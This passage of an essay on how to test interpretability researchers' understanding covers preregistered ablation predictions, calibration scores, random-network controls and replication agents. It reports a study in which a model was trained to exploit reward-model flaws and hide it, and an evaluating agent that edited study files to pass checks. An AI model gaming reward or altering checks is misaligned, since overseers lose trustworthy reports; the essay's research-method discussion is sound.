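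They disagree much less about safety. Potts is optimistic about the long run, but writes that interpretability "has not really come close" to making AI safer. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without finding any circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. Potts calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas, so this concession is probably the most reliable judgement in the dispute.

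### Researchers who reported failure

Successful explanations are much easier to publish than failed ones, so the literature can make the field look better at explaining models than it is. Only a few teams have said how often they failed. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, reported useful insight on about a quarter of their prompts.

One team studied how Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, obeys an instruction not to say a particular word. For example, the researchers told a model not to say "California" and then asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. Forbidding the right answer lowered the odds that the model would give it by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

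In the smallest model, 35 of 1,057 components produced this effect. Seven were layers of neurons, which the team left out because researchers knew little about how to explain them. The other 28 were attention heads that worked in various ways, and even the most important ones relied on faulty rules. The team then gave up on a full explanation.

Even this partial understanding led to a successful prediction. Some heads suppressed any word they attended to, so the researchers looked for ways to make them attend to the wrong word. They told the model that it was an assistant "from California" and must not say "floor". When they asked about the bridge, it answered "Bay" instead of "California". The team had failed by its own standard, but it had learned enough to break the model on purpose. Some published circuits have never enabled anyone to do this.

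The researchers suggested that some behaviour may have no explanation simpler than running the whole model. They called this a conjecture, and their evidence is fairly weak. They found a messy mechanism in one small model, but it may have a simpler description that they missed. They also couldn't find a similar trick for the largest Llama-2 model, though they hadn't tried very hard.

Anthropic's researchers tried to explain much smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits, one of the simplest standard tasks in machine learning. Such a network is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. But the researchers couldn't make sense of the neurons in a network with just one hidden layer. They wrote that the problem was "harder than we expected", and eventually moved on to language models.

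## Checks that score the researcher

Too few forecasts have been recorded to show whether interpretability researchers are calibrated, but a research group could test its own members within a week. Two possible tests adapt the psychology experiments on explaining devices and judging texts, though no known study has used either on interpretability researchers. In a more direct test, researchers would predict the result of each ablation, with probabilities, before running it. A few researchers have tried something close to this on themselves.

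### Explain the circuit, then rate it again

The procedure for zippers and can openers needs only small changes to work for circuits:

1. The researcher learns a scale from 1 to 7, using sample explanations of a circuit that isn't in the test. For the quotation circuit, a 1 might be "some neurons detect quotation marks", while a 7 would give the role of every part and connection.
2. The researcher rates how well they understand several circuits, including one of their own.
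3. With the paper, the code and any AI assistant closed, the researcher writes out the full causal chain for one circuit, saying at each step which part reads what, what it computes and where the result goes.
4. The researcher answers a diagnostic question whose answer somebody has already measured.
5. The researcher rates their understanding again, sees the measured answer, and gives a final rating.

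A good diagnostic question for the IOI circuit is whether GPT-2 still ranks "Mary" above the repeated name when an experimenter reverses the S-inhibition heads' information about where the repeated name first appeared but leaves their information about which name it is unchanged. On average, it doesn't. Someone who remembers only that these heads "suppress the repeated name" could easily get this wrong.

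Working from memory matters because people tend to mistake what they can look up for what they know. Shiffrin and colleagues expect illusions of deep understanding to increase as outside sources, including AI, become easier to consult. But researchers normally work with their notes open, so it would be worth repeating the third step with the notes to see how much the explanation improves.

A fall in the rating is hard to interpret by itself, because the researcher may just have started using the scale more strictly. Including a procedure, such as running a standard patching experiment, helps check for this. Ratings for procedures hardly fell in the original studies, so if this one falls too, the researcher is probably rating more strictly. The diagnostic question gives a better measure. If researchers who rate themselves at 6 answer it correctly no more often than those who rate themselves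 at 3, the ratings are poor evidence of understanding.

The closest thing to a test of researchers is Fisher and Keil's work, in which educated participants overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field. Gaviria and Corredor note that other work has also found this illusion in experts. None of the participants were explaining something they had discovered themselves.

### Write a summary the next day

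The delayed summary is a test for readers of circuit papers, such as reviewers or researchers deciding whether to build on a result. Suppose a researcher reads six papers on Monday. On Tuesday, looking only at the titles, they write a few sentences about what each circuit computes and how. Then they predict their score on a five-question test for each paper. The researcher knows from the start that the questions will be about what various interventions would do, because readers who don't know what kind of test to expect tend to judge how much they remember.

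The group can then calculate gamma, which measures whether the researcher did better on the papers they expected to do better on. They can also compare the average predicted score with the average actual score, since summaries that improve gamma may leave the researcher just as overconfident. Six papers give only 15 pairs to compare, so the gamma for one person will be noisy. To learn whether the summaries help, the group could have people rate a random half of the papers without writing anything. The researcher has to write the summary down, because silent recall made little difference in the earlier experiments.

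### Predict the ablations

Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and recommends preregistration and formal models to help scientists find where their understanding fails. Circuits are well suited to preregistration because anyone with the network can run a new intervention in seconds. The researcher first publishes a dated copy of the explanation. Somebody else then lists interventions, and the researcher gives a probability for a precise claim about each one, for example that ablating a certain head will reduce the logit difference by at least half on 200 new sentences. They then run every intervention and report every result.

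Suppose a researcher makes 20 predictions at 90% and 13 prove correct. The hit rate is 65%, so the researcher is overconfident by 25 percentage points. At 90%, each correct prediction adds 0.01 to the total error and each wrong one adds 0.81:

Brier score = (13 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81) / 20 = 5.80 / 20 = 0.29

The researcher would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50% every time. The 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is wide, from about 43% to 82%, but it excludes 90%. A researcher who was right 90% of the time would get 13 or fewer correct in only about one in 400 such tests.

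That calculation assumes the predictions succeed or fail independently. If all 20 depend on the same belief about one attention head, a single mistake could make seven of them fail, and those failures would be much weaker evidence of general overconfidence. It is better to spread the predictions over several parts of the circuit or over several circuits.

### Choosing interventions that could prove the researcher wrong

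A good Brier score is easy to get if the questions are easy. Most ablations of single heads have little effect. If 18 of 20 do nothing noticeable, a person who has never seen the explanation can say "90% no effect" every time and score 0.09. A researcher's score therefore needs a comparison with such a forecaster:

skill = 1 − (researcher's Brier score / uninformed forecaster's Brier score)

A researcher who scores 0.06 on these questions has a skill of one third, while a score of 0.09 means a skill of zero, however impressive it may look. The uninformed forecaster should know the network, the task and the list of interventions, but not the explanation. This could be a colleague or a language model. The comparison is needed in practice, because the data that researchers use to evaluate automatic explanations can contain shortcuts that make the explanation unnecessary. *Scoring Explanations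 Without Reading Them* (2026) is about such shortcuts.

The researcher who found the circuit should not choose the interventions, because researchers who choose their own tests will pick ones they feel sure about. It would be enough to list the possible combinations of part, replacement activity and sentence type, and let a random number generator choose among them. A fixed share of the interventions should come from inside the circuit, because otherwise nearly all of them will be ablations that have no effect.

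The tests should also use data that played no part in finding the explanation. Putting new names in the same sentences is a weak test. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the second name in the IOI sentences, the isolated circuit behaved differently from the full network, which the original sentences could not have revealed. If the researcher claims that the mechanism is general, some predictions should be about a retrained network.

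Even an unfamiliar intervention is useless if every plausible explanation predicts the same result. In modular addition, removing one of the network's frequencies should hurt performance under both the Clock and the Pizza accounts. The two accounts differ on whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers, so testing that can tell them apart. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) offers a way to check an intervention before seeing its output. Once researchers have named the candidate mechanisms, they can use the internal states an experiment reaches to work out which pairs of mechanisms it can distinguish. The group could drop any intervention that distinguishes none of them.

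### Researchers who registered their predictions

The best example with probabilities is Zhu's (2026) *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*. Zhu studied what happens inside a language model when someone merges two specialised versions of it by adding up their weight changes. The project had 81 registered predictions, 14 of them from the original study. Ten of those 14 came with a numerical probability.

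| Outcome | Probabilities Zhu had given | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Held | 70%, 65%, 60%, 55%, 50% | 60% |
| Failed | 70%, 60%, 55%, 45% | 57.5% |
| Partly held | 70% | 70% |

Across the nine predictions that clearly held or failed, Zhu's average confidence was 59% and the hit rate was 56%, which is close for so few predictions. But the Brier score is 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, because Zhu was about as confident in the predictions that failed as in those that held. Including the one prediction that partly held changes the score to 0.23 if it counts as a success, or 0.27 if it counts as a failure. Zhu seems to have had a good sense of how uncertain the project was, but little idea of which predictions would fail.

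The other four predictions had only the word "high" beside them. Two held and two partly held, and nobody can score them.

Three of the ten predictions were about what would happen when Zhu removed a particular signal from the merged model. Zhu gave them probabilities of 65%, 55% and 50%, and all three came true. Zhu made these predictions after the first results had contradicted some earlier expectations, so learning from those mistakes probably helped.

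Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered 42 predictions about small language models that learn to write "she" after a girl's name and later stop doing so. Of these, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 couldn't be scored. The success rate among scored predictions is 65%, the same as in the worked example. Li and Sreedhar gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether they expected to do better.

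Their rules for unscoreable predictions are worth copying. They decided in advance to void a prediction if the measuring instrument failed its own checks, or if an edit to the training data also damaged unrelated abilities. One of the predictions they voided would otherwise have counted as a success. They also trained three more networks, which they have deliberately left unexamined so they can test later predictions on them.

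Both projects did better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Zhu correctly predicted which of two pairs of tasks would produce more of a certain internal signal, but expected a ratio between 1.3 and 2.0 and found one between 1.02 and 1.15. Li and Sreedhar correctly predicted that turning the evidence for a rule against it would destroy the rule, both for pronouns and for the choice between "a" and "an". But they expected the "a" or "an" rule to survive when the evidence for and against it was about equal, and it was already breaking down at that point. Both predictions from their theory of how much evidence a rule needs also failed. Researchers will therefore look better when they are scored only on direction than when they are scored on size.

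Researchers can still change a plan after registering it, so it helps to record the changes. In the study of IOI circuits, Mahale kept a file of every deviation and recorded its date and whether Mahale had decided on it before or after seeing the affected result. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) also separates its registered predictions from amendments made before an experiment and from analyses added during revision.

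### Pass marks set before the analysis

Researchers can also commit beforehand to how well an explanation must perform. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical pass marks for explaining a transformer with 104,448 weights. The network reads a sequence of three kinds of brackets and outputs, at each position, which bracket is there, how many are still open and whether the sequence has been valid so far. McCann applied the marks to this network and then to four retrained ones.

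| Test | Pass mark | Original network | Retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the algorithm's answers and the network's probabilities | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | Three passed, one scored 0.00019 |
| Error in the weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured ablation effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

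McCann admits that the three passes on the original network are worthless as evidence. The plan was to write the algorithm by hand and compare it with the network, but McCann instead used the network's own weights, slightly rearranged and labeled, so the error in the weights had to be zero. The planned method of predicting the effects of interventions did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding, so even a wrong explanation would have passed that test.

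The network could fail the remaining test, and it did, missing the threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported a near-miss instead of changing the threshold, and traced most of the gap to positions where the network's output is ambiguous between two neighbouring depths. The test can detect a bad mismatch, since the gap grew by a factor of nearly a thousand when McCann deliberately merged pairs of depths in the network's output. But the test compares the network with the correct answers, so a network that solved the task by some other mechanism would do just as well.

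McCann learned the most from the failures on the retrained networks. Predictions about which parts matter, based on the first network, did not carry over, even though a standard comparison matched 98% of the SAE features. When McCann applied an SAE from one network to the activity of another, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average. Applying a single rotation to the activity almost completely fixed the reconstructions. McCann concluded that independently trained networks hold similar information in rotated coordinates, and then found the same pattern in nine copies of Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. McCann says the fixed marks made failures "sharp instead of negotiable".

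Setting a pass mark in advance restrains a researcher only if the rest of the test is also fixed in advance. McCann calls one change to the training the project's only deviation from the original plan, although the hand-written algorithm, the prediction method and the number of test samples also changed. The paper discloses all of these changes, so readers can see that the near-perfect correlations are meaningless.

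### Error bounds for tests chosen along the way

Researchers rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They look at the score after 100 prompts, continue if it is disappointing, and look for failures if it seems too good. An ordinary confidence interval is not valid in this case, because researchers who can choose when to stop can wait for a lucky score.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts statistical methods that allow both habits. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim is about, and with what frequencies. The method then gives a sequence of intervals, one for each number of tests, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. The researcher can therefore stop at any point. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends this far on either side of the average after n tests:

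bₙ = √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the permitted chance of error, 0.05 for a 95% guarantee. After 2,000 tests the margin is 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for the equivalent interval with the number of tests fixed in advance, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the margin. A more complex version, which narrows the margin when scores vary little, reduced it to about half a point in Asiaee's experiments with GPT-2.

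The score needs a further correction when researchers choose tests in response to earlier results. Suppose that 90% of the interventions a claim covers are of type A, where the explanation always works, and 10% are of type B, where it always fails. The true score is 0.90. A researcher who becomes suspicious of type B might draw 30% of further tests from type B alone and the rest in the original proportions. Type B then makes up 37% of these tests, and their plain average falls to 0.63. To let researchers look for failures without distorting the score, Asiaee weights each result by how often the intervention should have come up divided by how often it did. The weight for type A is 0.90/0.63 = 1.43, which brings the average back to 0.63 × 1.43 = 0.90.

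On the IOI task, Asiaee measured how much of GPT-2's normal behaviour returned after restoring a circuit's heads in a disrupted run. With the more elaborate version, it took 102 tests to certify that a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 90%, and 110 to certify the same for three heads. Because the three-head circuit can be certified almost as quickly, the certificate provides very little evidence about whether the 13-head circuit is complete.

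The result also depends on which interventions the researcher declares. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, one simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when Asiaee swapped each unit with a probability of 10%, but only 69% of the time at 50%. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement under different interventions. Asiaee says that the method makes an estimate reliable but can't show that the chosen measure captures the real mechanism.

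It also needs more data than a person is likely to provide. With 20 right-or-wrong predictions, the simple margin would be 50 percentage points. A researcher who can't make hundreds of predictions should decide how many to make beforehand and use an ordinary interval.

### How well experts predict experiments in other sciences

Social scientists have much more experience of forecasting results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

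*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Toussaert and Imai) reports similar optimism in a preliminary analysis of 104 papers. Survey forecasts gave studies an average 55% chance of replicating, and 42% did. In one example, economists expected people to return 69% of lost wallets whether the wallet was empty or contained $13. People returned 39% of the empty wallets and 57% of those with $13. Individual forecasts were very noisy, but averaging forecasts from as few as five people produced most of the possible improvement. An interpretability group could therefore get a useful forecast for each intervention by asking five colleagues.

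The results are worse in medicine. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* asked experts about five attempts to repeat laboratory studies, none of which succeeded. Forecasts of whether the new result would be statistically significant had an average Brier score of 0.55, which is as bad as giving each attempt a 74% chance of success. Forecasts of the effect's size scored 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. But there were only five studies, so a single run of failures was enough to make anyone optimistic look badly calibrated.

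All these people were predicting somebody else's experiment. The closest parallel to a researcher making predictions about their own circuit is *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, in which trial leaders forecast recruitment, closing dates and main results, and were too optimistic. The comparison isn't perfect, because trial leaders wait years for a result, while an interpretability researcher may already have run dozens of similar ablations. That experience should help, but only with interventions like those they have already tried.

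### Objections to scoring researchers

Researchers get their best expected Brier score by reporting their true confidence, but they could still game the score by choosing easy questions, or by making several sets of predictions in private and publishing only the best one. Registering predictions publicly and having someone else choose the interventions make this harder. In an update of their analysis, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) also list strategic incentives among the problems of forecasting research, and note that there is little evidence on whether collecting forecasts changes anything.

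Another worry is that people can predict well without understanding. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that predicts which of two research ideas will work better. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time and beat human experts by a large margin, but this doesn't prove that it understood why the better ideas worked. Similarly, a researcher who has run hundreds of ablations may be able to predict which heads matter from experience alone. One remedy is to give the researcher's written explanation to a colleague who has never worked on the network. If the colleague predicts better than an uninformed forecaster, the explanation itself must contain useful information.

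A failed prediction shows that the researcher's understanding is incomplete, but the explanation under test may still be true. Wang and colleagues were right about what the name movers in the IOI circuit do, but they were wrong about the rest of the network, and the circuit's backup heads surprised them.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because researchers can keep trying different set-ups until one works and readers will never see the others. Some people think preregistration is pointless for such experiments, and the paper quotes a version of their argument from 2023, about experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. It proposes that researchers also disclose how many versions they tried beforehand. The case for preregistering cheap experiments applies just as well to ablations. The main drawback is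 the time it takes, since somebody has to draw the interventions and several people have to think about each one. This may not be worth doing for a circuit that nobody will use.

Small samples are the hardest problem to avoid. If the researcher in the worked example had got 16 of 20 right, the interval would have run from 58% to 92%, too wide to show whether they were overconfident. With 80 of 100 right, it would have run from 71% to 87%, which excludes 90%. Few researchers will make 100 careful predictions about one circuit, so a group that wants to detect moderate overconfidence will have to pool predictions from several people and projects. The result will then describe the group and may not apply to any one member.

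## Checks that do not depend on the researcher's judgement

When researchers predict the results of ablations on a network that nobody fully understands, all their predictions may come true and their explanation may still be wrong in ways the experiments didn't test. One way around this is to try the method on a system whose workings somebody already knows, and compare the explanation with those workings.

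### A processor that engineers understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor from early home computers. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain. The chip ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

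Engineers know how this chip works. It fetches instructions, keeps numbers in small stores called registers, and adds them in an arithmetic unit. A good method should reveal at least some of this.

Jonas and Kording first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. A transistor might help to add two numbers, for example, which one game needs and another doesn't. But a neuroscientist might have concluded from these results that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

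| Method | What it seemed to show | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors serve a single game | Transistors carry out basic operations that any program can use |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the screen | Some transistors respond to the brightness of the latest pixel | Their job has no direct connection with brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the switching |
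| Summarise all activity in a few components | Components that match the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory | How the chip uses these signals to run a program |

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but not how the chip processes information. The first row of the table matters for interpretability because researchers there also ablate parts one at a time and name each part after the task it disrupts. But they also have better tools, such as copying activity between runs and designing inputs to separate two explanations, while Jonas and Kording used only three programs. The study is good evidence that ablations and correlations are not enough, but it provides little evidence about what stronger experiments would have found.

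### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can also train neural networks to carry out mechanisms chosen in advance, which gives them a known answer to check interpretations against. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained this way. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the usual faithfulness score on ten of these networks and on four published circuits, including the one for IOI.

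They made rival circuits of the same size by swapping some parts of each known circuit for parts outside it. They then checked whether, of two circuits, the one that gave the network's own answers more often on new prompts also had the better faithfulness score. When they replaced the activity outside the circuits with activity from other prompts, the worse of two rival circuits scored better in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs on InterpBench, and in 4.4% to 7.8% on the published circuits. When they used zeros instead, the worse circuit scored better in up to 70% of pairs. In one InterpBench network, the rivals that wrongly scored better than the known circuit reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the network's answers than it did.

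Geng and colleagues blame the replacements, which change the inputs to the parts that remain. A circuit can then score well because it works on unnatural inputs, even if it poorly explains how the model handles normal ones. They restored some of the original signals in 100 cases where the score had led to the wrong choice, and 96 of the choices reversed.

They had selected those 100 cases, so the 96% may not apply more widely. They also decided which circuit was better by running each one with activity from other prompts, so some of the errors with zero ablation are disagreements between two kinds of ablation, similar to those Miller and colleagues found for IOI. When the score and the test of which circuit was better used the same kind of ablation, most errors were small. For IOI, the wrongly preferred circuit was on average 2.75 percentage points worse than its rival. The score is a reasonable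 guide when the gap between two circuits is large, but a researcher who uses it to pick the best of many similar circuits will often pick the wrong one.

### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether people can find something that others have hidden in a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even where the grading was flawed. The model first learned about these flaws from invented documents. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and to conceal this. It also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents.

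Four teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what, and had three days to find out. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not.

This is one of the few tests in which people had to discover a fact about a large model and could then find out whether they were right. But it is weak evidence for interpretability in particular, because the winning teams combined sparse autoencoders with conversations and searches of the training data. That data described the graders' faults outright, so someone could find them with a good text search, without looking inside the model. In a follow-up study that was no longer blind, some very simple techniques also worked. For example, the model produced information about the faults when the researchers had it write the user's side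 of the conversation instead of its own.

Organisers of future games could separate these explanations by giving some teams only the training data and others only the weights. They could also measure calibration directly by requiring each team to state the probability that its answer is correct before they reveal the truth.

### Networks with nothing to find

A network with no mechanism, made by giving every weight a random value, is much easier to build than one with a known mechanism. If a method finds an explanation in the random network too, then finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that the explanation is correct. Korznikov and colleagues used partly random baselines in this way to test sparse autoencoders.

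*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such controls for the whole field and takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis, which tests thousands of small volumes of the brain separately, found activity in the salmon's brain that was related to the task. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests of dead tissue will produce about 50 false alarms. The analysis should have corrected for the number of tests.

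The paper describes a similar result from a version of BERT with random weights. Several measures of its activity were correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe trained on its activity predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon.

The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about its input. It scrambles the words, but consistently, so a probe can learn which patterns go with "awful" and which with "wonderful". Comparing the probe only with guessing credits the network with information that was already in the text.

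The proposed remedy is a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and counts the number of copies, k, on which it scores at least as well as on the trained one:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and 3 of 100 randomised copies do at least as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which still passes the usual 5% threshold. The researchers tried the test on three kinds of information that probes can find in language models, using 100 randomised copies for each.

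| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Much better in every layer | Not reliably better in any layer |
| Each word's part of speech (BERT) | Better | Reliably better only in the middle layers |
| The latitude and longitude of a place (Pythia-160m) | Much better | Reliably better in the final layers |

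The claim about places held up, but the comparison with guessing had made it look stronger than it was. In this test, the researchers kept the network's embeddings (the lists of numbers with which it first represents each token) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the trained layers do add to the network's representation of space, but much of it is already present in the embeddings.

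BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the result for film reviews. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, although not enough to pass the test. The early layers contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but much of it comes straight from the embeddings. What the test can show depends on what the researcher randomises, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to report that choice. Researchers can instead shuffle the labels, which takes little compute, or use a partly trained copy of the network.

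Even an explanation that beats a random network may not be the only one that fits. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that has one input, 0 or 1, and two parts, A and B, which both copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. A researcher can tell them apart by setting A to 1 while the input is 0, because the network then outputs 1 but the circuit with only B predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish the candidate circuits.

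Patching one part at a time can miss such differences. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* notes that this method generally can't show whether a head would have the same effect if an earlier head changed, though circuit explanations usually assume it would. The researchers tested this assumption in the IOI circuit by changing two heads together. In the median run, changing an S-inhibition head shifted a name mover's effect by 2.62% of its usual size, with the name mover's output held fixed. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence patterns. The researchers call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads remained unresolved, but the test could have contradicted a common assumption and instead supported it.

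### Rerunning whole studies

These checks all depend on researchers having done what their papers describe. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system for checking whether they did. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read a study's paper, run its code, repeat the experiments and test whether the findings hold on new models or data. A fresh copy of the agent repeats the experiments without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions.

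The team examined 30 interpretability studies. People wrote ten of them, including well-known work on locating and editing facts in GPT models. An AI agent produced the other twenty, ten by repeating known results and ten by investigating open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

| | AI repeats of known results | AI work on open questions | Human-written studies |
|---|---|---|---|
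| Average pass rate over the checks | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Studies that failed the check on statistical uncertainty | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and human experts | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time a human expert needed | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

Over 90% of the 30 studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the results support the conclusions. These figures sound worse than they are, because Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed even once. The reproducibility checks also covered repeated or unnecessary code, which doesn't make a result wrong.

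Some of the individual failures were more serious. One AI agent that repeated the IOI study concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the network's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the right conclusion from its training. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples; the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. Among the human-written studies, one lacked the code for two sets of experiments in the paper, and another had a file that wouldn't open.

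The human experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed, mostly by running the code. The experts were still better at some things. One noticed that a score reported for a neuron came from a single task instead of the average over all tasks. The system's agreement with the experts fell to about 45% when the team stopped it from running code or showed it only the report, which put it in much the same position as a reviewer who reads only the paper.

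The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each study had only one judge, so we can't tell whether 80% is higher or lower than the agreement between two independent experts. In early runs, the evaluating agent sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, so the team had to restrict its access. The checks on whether findings generalise required only one successful example, so passing them is weak evidence that a mechanism exists in other models.

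MechEvalAgent starts from the original code, so it may repeat the original mistakes. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system, also called Mechanist, the main claim of each of 16 recent papers, on topics from emotion to safety. The system had to design and run its own experiments to test each claim, without seeing the paper or its code.

Three human experts gave Mechanist 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for the design of its experiments, 92.2% for carrying them out and 86.5% for analysing the results. These scores were roughly 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's on the same claims. Part of the difference came from Mechanist making expert choices, such as using separate data to set the strength of an intervention, where Claude Code used a fixed strength without trying others.

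The percentages measure how soundly the system worked, not how many of the 16 claims held up. A rerun can earn full marks while contradicting the paper if it includes a plausible explanation for the disagreement. The number of confirmed claims would matter much more for judging calibration, especially alongside the confidence the original authors expressed. The experiment does show that such independent tests are now cheap enough to run on many papers at once.

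### When the answer key is another explanation

Developers often test such systems by checking whether they reach the same conclusions as published research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent this way on six published circuit analyses, including two of IOI in different models. The researchers told the agent which parts belonged to each circuit and asked it to work out what each part does. Another model compared the agent's explanations with those in the papers. The agent did fairly well, but the researchers came to doubt what its score meant.

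One reason was that the published explanations weren't always right. An earlier paper had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160m a previous token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this label, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The original label was for IOI sentences, where the head may behave more regularly, but someone who reads "previous token head" will expect it to attend to the previous token in nearly any text. The agent also disagreed with the published role of several heads in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. A scorer who trusts the papers would mark the agent down for each disagreement, even where the agent is right.

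The other problem was that the agent could draw on its memory of published work. When Haklay and colleagues asked the model behind their agent, Claude Opus 4.1, about the IOI circuit, it listed specific heads and their roles without running any experiments. It had never mentioned this knowledge while working on the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms. For the task about objects in boxes, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

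To test whether the agent used its experiments, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the results it received. Its explanations got much worse only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. So the agent did need evidence, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could detect the pattern despite a lot of noise or filled the gaps from memory.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check a researcher's grouping of attention heads without knowing the correct grouping. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Swapping heads within a group should therefore change the output less than swapping heads from different groups. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping groups.

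Across the five circuits scored, random groupings got between −0.28 and −0.18, human experts' groupings got between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07. Every expert grouping beat the random ones, so the experts had clearly found something real. But even their best score is low, which suggests that heads placed in the same category in these papers still vary a lot. Two heads with the same role may also respond to different tokens, so the measure may be partly responsible for the low scores.

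### Replication by people

AI systems that have read the literature are poor independent checks, at least on famous results, so people still need to repeat studies. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposes a team that would do this full time, and says that nobody has systematically reviewed and verified empirical AI safety papers.

Second Look Research publishes open replications of AI safety and interpretability research. In the summer of 2026 it ran a fellowship in which newcomers to the field replicated influential papers and found that the published code was often incomplete or used different settings from the paper. The group plans to rerun its replications whenever a major new model comes out, at a cost of up to about $5,000 each in most cases. The results it has highlighted are mostly about how models behave and what they write when they reason, so we have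 not yet learned much about circuits from them.

Replicating a study by running its original code mainly confirms that the researchers copied their numbers correctly. Writing new code from the paper's description is more likely to expose bugs and questionable choices, but it takes far longer, and it earns little credit because a successful replication is hard to publish as new research.

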